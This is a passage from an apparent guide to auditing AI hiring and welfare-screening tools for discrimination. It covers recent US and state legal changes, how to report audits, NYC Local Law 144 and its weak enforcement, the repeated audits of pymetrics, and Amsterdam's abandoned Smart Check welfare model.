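The executive order did not repeal Title VII. Private applicants can still sue, and what they have to prove in court has not changed. The order told federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement and review their pending cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had earlier supported Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, and had cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that it has since deleted. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to review proceedings that rely on disparate impact. An auditor who reports an unjustified gap in a US hiring tool should therefore expect more interest from private lawyers and state agencies than from the EEOC or FTC.

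In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the federal law against credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau reasons that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised such claims for employment, age and housing. The Court has never ruled on whether they are available for credit. Earlier regulators had relied on a 1976 Senate report's instruction that courts follow employment cases such as *Duke Power*.

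The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB has also told Congress that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A gap in a loan model's approval rates will no longer be enough to interest the bureau. Documents about why the lender chose an input, or a query showing that a signal of race changes the model's decisions, would be more relevant. The gap still matters for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act also covers. It also matters in states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, where lenders still face strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

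Two lawsuits could restore the old rule. One was already pending in federal court in Washington, DC, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). An auditor of a lender should keep the outcome data in case either succeeds.

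Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government, as Mills describes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026):

| State | Rule | What it means for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect | Selection rates matter even without evidence of intent |
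| Connecticut | Since October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself by saying that it used an automated tool; the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing | The employer has a reason to disclose its tests, but passing them does not protect it automatically |
| Colorado | In May 2026, SB 26-189 replaced the state's 2024 AI Act | Audit plans that follow the 2024 Act need revision |

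Connecticut's definition of an automated tool covers only technology that "meaningfully alters" the outcome of an employment decision, so an auditor there needs both the scores and records of how recruiters used them.

California's existing discrimination law may apply directly to vendors. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday for its own conduct at its California headquarters, without requiring the plaintiffs to base the company's liability on its customers' liability. If that interpretation stands, vendors will have more reason to keep evidence that no single customer could collect about how their tools perform across many employers.

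The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so before then an auditor may find that a vendor has never documented a check of its data for bias. EU rules on direct and indirect discrimination already apply, so the missing documentation would not excuse an employer whose screening puts group B at an unjustified disadvantage.

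## Writing the report, and what mandatory audits have delivered

Most people affected by an audit will see only its report, so the report has to let them judge the finding without repeating the work. Published reports often leave out information they need to do this. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 bias audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published under New York City's Local Law 144. In 62% of the audits, they could not tell which job the tool was for, and in 86% they could not tell when the employer had started using it. In a few, they could not find the auditor's name.

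### What a reader needs

A report on the invented hiring screen could open with a page like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The model's version and hash, the threshold in force from January to June, and the jobs it covered |
| Question | The impact ratio between groups A and B, which the auditor fixed in writing before seeing any data |
| Access | The full decision log, the employer's labels, and a copy of the system that matched 985 of 1,000 replayed decisions |
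| Data | 2,500 completed applications, the number of people with no recorded group, and the number who started the form but did not finish |
| Results | Selection rates of 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.86); true positive rates of 80% and 75% (gap between −1.5 and 11.5 points) |
| Tests not run | Sex, age, disability and combinations of traits |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, how much and when; who could edit the text; the auditor's other work for the employer or vendor |

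The list of tests not run is easy to leave out, but without it a reader may assume that the screen passed them.

The report should then go through the five claims. The evidence is strong on outcomes and mixed on errors. On cause, the rerun shows that the postcode rating produces part of the gap, but it doesn't show why group B's ratings are lower. On loss, 36 people in group B missed the chance of an interview because of the rating. Whether the employer broke the law is for a court to decide.

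Here are two ways to summarise the same audit:

- **Overclaim:** "The audit proves that the employer's AI illegally discriminated against group B, costing 60 people a job."
- **Accurate:** "From January to June, the screen selected 38% of group B's applicants and 50% of group A's, and rerunning it without the postcode rating narrowed the gap from 12 points to 4.5."

The 60 in the first sentence is 12% of group B's 500 applicants. This figure is based on the assumption that a fair screen would have selected both groups at the same rate, although a smaller share of group B had the label "qualified". The sentence also equates being selected with getting a job, but the employer hires about one in ten of the people it selects.

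Companies overclaim in the opposite direction. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently omitted how many applicants were in each group. In another audit, based entirely on invented test data, every result was coloured green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

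### Reporting missing data

The number of people with no recorded group is of little use until the auditor calculates how much they could change the result. Suppose 100 more people had applied to the invented employer without stating their group. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all such applicants belong to one group, and calculate that group's selection rate first as if the tool had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all. For group B, the rates are 190 out of 600 and 290 out of 600, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97.

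An auditor with the log can do better, because it records what happened to those 100 people. If the screen selected 30 and rejected 70, the ratio must lie between 0.66 and 0.86, however those people divide between the two groups. Group B does worse throughout that range, so the missing data cannot account for the whole gap, but the ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

### Remedies, retests and monitoring

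A recommended remedy should address a cause that the audit has established. For the invented screen, that means halving the weight on the postcode rating or dropping it. An employer in Illinois may have to drop it because state law prohibits using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains in *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Changing the model does not help people it has already rejected. The employer could ask a recruiter to read the application of everyone whose result changes from "reject" to "select" in the rerun. This review should cover both groups, because limiting it to the 36 people in group B would itself treat applicants differently by race.

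Each recommendation also needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that published reports name the people who reviewed the results and explain how the organisation decides what to change.

The ratio of 0.91 without the postcode rating comes from past applicants, so the auditor should test the revised screen on new ones. If selection rates stay the same, the auditor would need about 1,900 applications, or four and a half months' worth, for the ratio's whole 95% interval to lie above 0.8. The retest should repeat all the original tests, because equalising selection rates can widen a gap in error rates. The employer should commission another retest whenever it changes the model, the inputs or the threshold, or starts using the screen for a different kind of job.

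If the employer monitors the ratio monthly between audits, the figures will be noisy. The screen handles about 417 applications a month, about 83 of them from group B. Even if the revised screen's long-run ratio stayed at 0.91, the monthly ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about 18% of months. A ratio calculated over a rolling six months would do so less than 2% of the time, but would be slower to reveal a real change. The employer can use the rolling figure for the ratio and check other things monthly, such as the overall selection rate and the version number in the log. It should decide in advance which results will trigger an investigation and which will make it switch the screen off.

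### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether a legal mandate produces useful audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to audit commercial algorithms for bias and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

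The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The implementing rule, reproduced with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The invented screen is covered if recruiters open only the applications it selects. If they gave its score the same weight as a work sample, the employer could argue the law did not apply, and outsiders would have no way to check.

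An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. The rule does not bar the employer from choosing and paying the auditor.

If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. Auditors have to make these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

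The employer then publishes a summary on its website, including the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the law counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark. One of New York City's own example audits covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of Asian women score above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and the rule does not require a confidence interval. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool, although applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

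An audit that meets these requirements supports only a claim about outcomes. Wright and colleagues call it a "disparate impact audit" instead of a bias audit, because it measures one type of bias and covers only race and gender.

### Why the median can hide a disparity

A scoring rate shows what would happen if an employer advanced the top half of its applicants. Real thresholds vary, and two groups can have the same median score but very different shares of high scorers. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters, using data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and used a cut-off of 50.

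For one model, candidates of two or more races had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median, which the city's formula for scores uses, but 0.75 at the company's actual cut-off. An audit that followed the formula would have reported a ratio above four-fifths for this group, even though the ratio in the company's decisions was below it.

The median is unreliable because it can either hide a disparity or suggest one that the actual cut-off does not produce. Filippi and colleagues checked all ten models by gender and by ethnicity, and in four of the 20 cases the median and the actual cut-off gave results on opposite sides of 0.8 for some group. The median hid a disparity in three of them, though in one the results were as close as 0.80 and 0.79, and it suggested a false disparity in the fourth.

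Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements that use every possible threshold. One is the average impact ratio across all thresholds, and the other is the share of thresholds at which the ratio is at least 0.8, which was 65% for the group above. These could suit a vendor whose clients set their own cut-offs. When the cut-off is known, as it usually is for a tool already in use, they recommend just calculating selection rates at that cut-off. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but anyone with the scores could check the result.

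### Automating the audit

Because the law requires little more than counting and division, software can do most of the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe ITACA_144, a "lite" version of Eticas's auditing platform, which they say costs a fraction of what a manual audit does. Cheaper audits could bring in employers who would otherwise skip them, but such audits also give an auditor less opportunity to ask where the data came from or whether recruiters follow the hiring tool's advice.

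Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also criticise the law itself. They argue that the city never decided whether it wanted proportional outcomes or equal treatment of individuals, and that the choice of metric depends on that decision.

Their own fuller audits compare a client's hires with census figures for the city. That is a doubtful benchmark for many jobs, because the people qualified to be nurses or electricians differ demographically from the general population. They also compare the people who enter a system with those who get a favourable result, which is more informative about the system.

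### What employers published

Few audits are easy to find. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Null Compliance* describes a systematic search that found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Many employers had put these documents in different parts of their websites. An employer with no posted audit might be violating the law, but each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so it might have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also use no such tool. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

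Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search, in which a team of six spent hundreds of hours over 18 months on employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing the 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so these figures suggest a gap but don't show how large it is. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had overwritten the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

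In the 13 reports from the earlier search, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both results can be right, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The published ratios are also less solid than they look:

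- **Arithmetic:** 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.
- **Invented data:** 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. One auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator.
- **Pooled data:** The rule lets employers share an audit if each contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies seemed to contain results from the same analyses, so a reader could not tell how any one employer's applicants had fared.
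- **Unknown groups:** 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. When the researchers assigned all the missing people to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

The last figure is a worst case. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would fall to 28%.

Groves et al. (2024) studied public comments on the draft rules and interviewed firms that carry out the audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool and keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the requirements. The auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the law left enough room for interpretation for a dishonest company to pick favourable data.

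Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every version in a public, machine-readable archive. This would keep reports from being lost or hidden, at little cost. It would not prevent invented data unless the agency checked the submissions, and the audits would still leave out results for individual positions.

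### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called this enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one instance of non-compliance when it reviewed the audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances.

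According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has fully investigated them, and one company could account for several. DCWP had taken the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed employers with published audits. Reviewing that list could reveal faulty audits but not employers who had failed to publish any.

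DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but few reached it. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never got through to the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP also made little use of the city's own technology office, which was available to help it assess the tools.

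In its response, DCWP pointed to limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak, because DCWP receives few complaints and reviews only companies with published audits, so it is unlikely to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, track whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

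The city has since become more assertive about AI. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP around the start of 2026. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, 2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies in a speech that autumn. The department has gained staff, money and a new research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now. So far, these changes concern the city's capacity and priorities, and penalties for missing or faulty audits would be better evidence of enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no such penalties in mid-2025.

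Connecticut borrowed from New York's approach but does not require employers to audit their tools for bias. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants when an automated tool substantially influences a decision and what data it uses, according to Nelson Mullins.

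## Deployed systems that were audited more than once

An audit report describes one set of data from one period, so a second audit of the same system can reach a different result without either being wrong. Researchers have examined the hiring vendor pymetrics twice, first through its code and later through its applicants' results. Amsterdam ran tests at several stages on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and journalists then tested it again. Both systems passed an early test, but later data revealed disparities that test had not found.

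### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

The company told clients that every model it deployed complied with the four-fifths rule. Wilson and colleagues set out to check that claim for models that had not yet been deployed.

For each job, a pymetrics data scientist trained models on the gameplay of the client's high-performing staff. The data scientist then ran the models on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. The company assembled this group with equal shares of each protected category and compared pass rates at the 50th and 70th percentiles. If a model failed the rule, the data scientist had to look for another combination of inputs or ask the client to change how it chose the high-performing staff.

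The contract fixed five questions:

| Question | What the auditors did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories |
| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | Inspected the code and training data | No |
| Could a client get a biased model through by manipulating its employees' data? | Fed the code manipulated data | They tried and failed |
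| Could a careless or malicious pymetrics employee release a biased model? | Studied the release procedure | The software would allow it, but the procedure makes it difficult |
| Could the data preparation make the fairness check misleading? | Repeated the check with other ways of filling gaps in the data | They found no sign of it |

The fourth answer depends on people following the rules, because the software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the fairness check and uploading a model. The company instead required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, so two people would have had to collude to break the rules deliberately.

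For the fifth question, the auditors found that some racial groups had significantly more missing data than others, so filling the gaps with medians might have favoured one group. They tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model pymetrics had chosen still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. An employer that advanced only the top tenth of applicants would be using a cut-off above that range.

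Wilson and colleagues wrote that, within the audit's limits, they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit". They also identified the main weakness in the company's check, which was that the group it used to test for bias might not resemble the applicants for a given job. The group's members came from 191 countries, with about 40% from the US, and all had chosen to state their sex and race.

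For example, suppose a model recommends 60% of recent graduates and 40% of everyone else, whatever their race. If half of each racial group in the bias group are recent graduates, the model recommends 50% of each and passes. But if, among applicants for one job, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are recent graduates, the same model recommends 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a ratio of 0.79.

The company said it guarded against this by retesting deployed models on real applicants and replacing any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard, but it was outside the scope of their audit.

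### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues had the real applicants' results for about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. The applications were made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis in 2023 and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Testing each position separately gave a different picture:

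| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
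| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The finding for Black and Asian applicants easily holds after the correction, although about four of the 82 positions might still be due to chance. The finding for Hispanic applicants nearly disappears.

The 82 positions attracted 39,986 applications from Black applicants, an average of nearly 490 each. The average is high partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. Fewer than a quarter of the positions account for 80% of the affected applications, which suggests that a regulator could address most of the problem by starting with about 20 jobs.

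If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, out of 115,317 applications to the 47 positions. It is larger because far more Asian people applied. These totals are probably somewhat high, because they use the group with the highest recommendation rate in each position as the comparison, and a small group can have the highest rate by chance.

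Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities. For computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, even though eight of the 48 positions had an adverse impact on them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from several employers. An audit of pymetrics that followed this guidance could have reported the reassuring ratio of 0.90.

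When race and sex were combined, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to test such combinations. The company was interested in exploring them, but US regulators do not recognise combined groups, and choosing a less accurate model for the sake of such a group might have led to a legal dispute. The 43.8% figure should be read with the same caution as the totals above, because the combined groups are even smaller.

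### How much the missing data matters

Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants. In 2020 pymetrics had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures may be right, because employers decide whether pymetrics can give their applicants the survey. But if some employers never allowed it, their applicants' demographic data would be missing from both the bias group and the later study.

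Because of these gaps, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total, because they could not count positions with too few answers or people who did not state their race. They are probably right about the number of people and positions affected, but the 10.6% share could rise or fall with complete data, because the untested positions may have treated applicants more equally than the tested ones, or less equally.

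### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

| | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company's process block models that fail the four-fifths rule? | Did the models recommend real applicants of different races at different rates? |
| Data | Code from seven client projects, with the data from one | Scores and recommendations for 4.2 million applications |
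| People | Past players, balanced by group | Whoever applied |
| Unit | One model before release | One position after release |

The 2020 audit gave pymetrics's clients good evidence that the check existed and was hard to evade. A client could easily have mistaken this for evidence about its own applicants, but a check that works in testing can still miss bias in use.

The 2026 study could not have replaced the earlier audit, because no one can tell from selection rates alone whether a model took race as an input or whether anyone checked it before release. Since pymetrics already tested its models before release, a better remedy is to test each one on people who resemble the job's applicants and to keep testing after launch.

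Neither study shows whether the company's retesting worked. Pymetrics may have withdrawn some of the models for the 82 positions once it noticed the gaps, so those positions do not prove that the retesting failed. A third audit could settle this by comparing the date each disparity became detectable with the date the company replaced the model.

The later study also does not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted job performance, so they cannot say whether the recommendations were job-related. They could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they do not know whether a less discriminatory version was available. They also lacked records of interviews and hires, so they do not know how many of the 11,513 lost recommendations would have led to a job.

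### Rejections that follow an applicant

Because Bommasani and colleagues had one vendor's records from many employers, they could also identify models that employers shared, which no audit of a single employer could do. They found 42 models that served positions at more than one company. If one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, the applicant would get the same score at the next company using it, and might think that two employers had judged them separately.

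To find out whether some people would be rejected everywhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models. The company could produce results for 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each of them. But people apply for only a few jobs, so an applicant could still be rejected from all of them. In a simulation in which people applied more widely, though still to related jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

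The researchers compared this with the callbacks in Kline, Rose and Walters's study of large US companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. The comparison is imperfect, since that study covered entry-level jobs and the researchers had to decide which fictitious CVs counted as the same person. It still suggests that the extra repeated rejections come from companies sharing a vendor.

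### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam picked out suspicious welfare applications and sent them to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

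Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

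The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population the model would be used on. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

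### Choosing what to equalise

The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
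| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. Amsterdam chose the second, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate than the third, because the city only has to check the applications the model flagged. The third also requires knowing which unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them.

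The weakness of the city's standard is that it measures wrongful flags as a share of everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the standard exactly, but it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

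### Four tests with different results

Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model.

| What the city tested | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
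| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men, by 14%; non-Dutch nationals, by about 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, by nearly 100% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men, by about as much as before; almost no difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women, by 22%; Dutch nationals |

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data, making some cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants "investigation-worthy", and 400 of 1,000 Western applicants. A developer can give each of the 600 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 400 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25. For Western applicants, the 400 labelled "investigation-worthy" get a weight of 1.25 and the other 600 get 0.83. Both groups then have 500 weighted cases with each label, so the model can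 no longer learn that one group needs investigating more often. Amsterdam adjusted its data this way for nationality only.

After reweighting, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did an existing disparity between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between measures when it describes it as mathematically guaranteed. Still, reweighting gave the model no new information, so a trade-off of this kind was likely.

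Before the pilot, internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city published these results in a national register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* now lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry covers the corrected model's performance before the pilot but not what happened next.

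### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the original model's errors. It also sent more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

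Accounts differ on how good that last comparison is. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison depends on caseworkers' results on earlier applications.

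Nobody has established why the disparities reversed, but the excess of flags is easier to explain. A model trained on cases half of which needed investigating will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants need it. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate, but that would not necessarily have removed the gaps between groups.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The z-score would be 1.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the earlier correction was unreliable than that the model had a lasting bias against women.

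According to the Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second carried out any investigation and a third made the final decision. A wrongful flag therefore did not always lead to a full investigation, and some of the people wrongly flagged may have lost little more than time. To measure the harm, an auditor would need to know how many of them the first employee cleared.

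### The journalists' audit

The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model, the code and the documentation soon after a records request, whereas Rotterdam resisted for a long time. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

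The totals were confusion matrices for eight traits, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training data, the trial run and the pilot, with results for the model before and after reweighting. The reporters used them to confirm the city's main findings, and also found that in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had missed. The city later acknowledged that its own bias analysis had not considered parenthood, so even flawless tests of the traits it did cover would not have found this gap.

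The arrangement required trust because the city could have altered the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. However, officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same.

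### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city estimates it spent around €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

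The evidence on bias alone might have supported de Koning's request, because the pilot was small and the gaps had already changed direction once. But the evidence on effectiveness makes the decision easier to defend, since Smart Check was meant to spare people unnecessary investigations and was causing more of them.

Some opponents thought no test result could have justified the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had called on the city to abandon the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, for example, worse off than the totals suggested. The city's tests compared one trait at a time, so they could not show whether this had happened.

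After the pilot, caseworkers took over screening again. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping the model was also a decision to return to a biased process. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but postponed it several times.

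In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam listed its safeguards against bias in welfare decisions: a person always decides, a second person checks the decision, and staff do not ask about or record applicants' religion or origin. None of these would show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag some groups more often than others. To repeat that test by origin, an auditor would have to get data on applicants' origin from another source.
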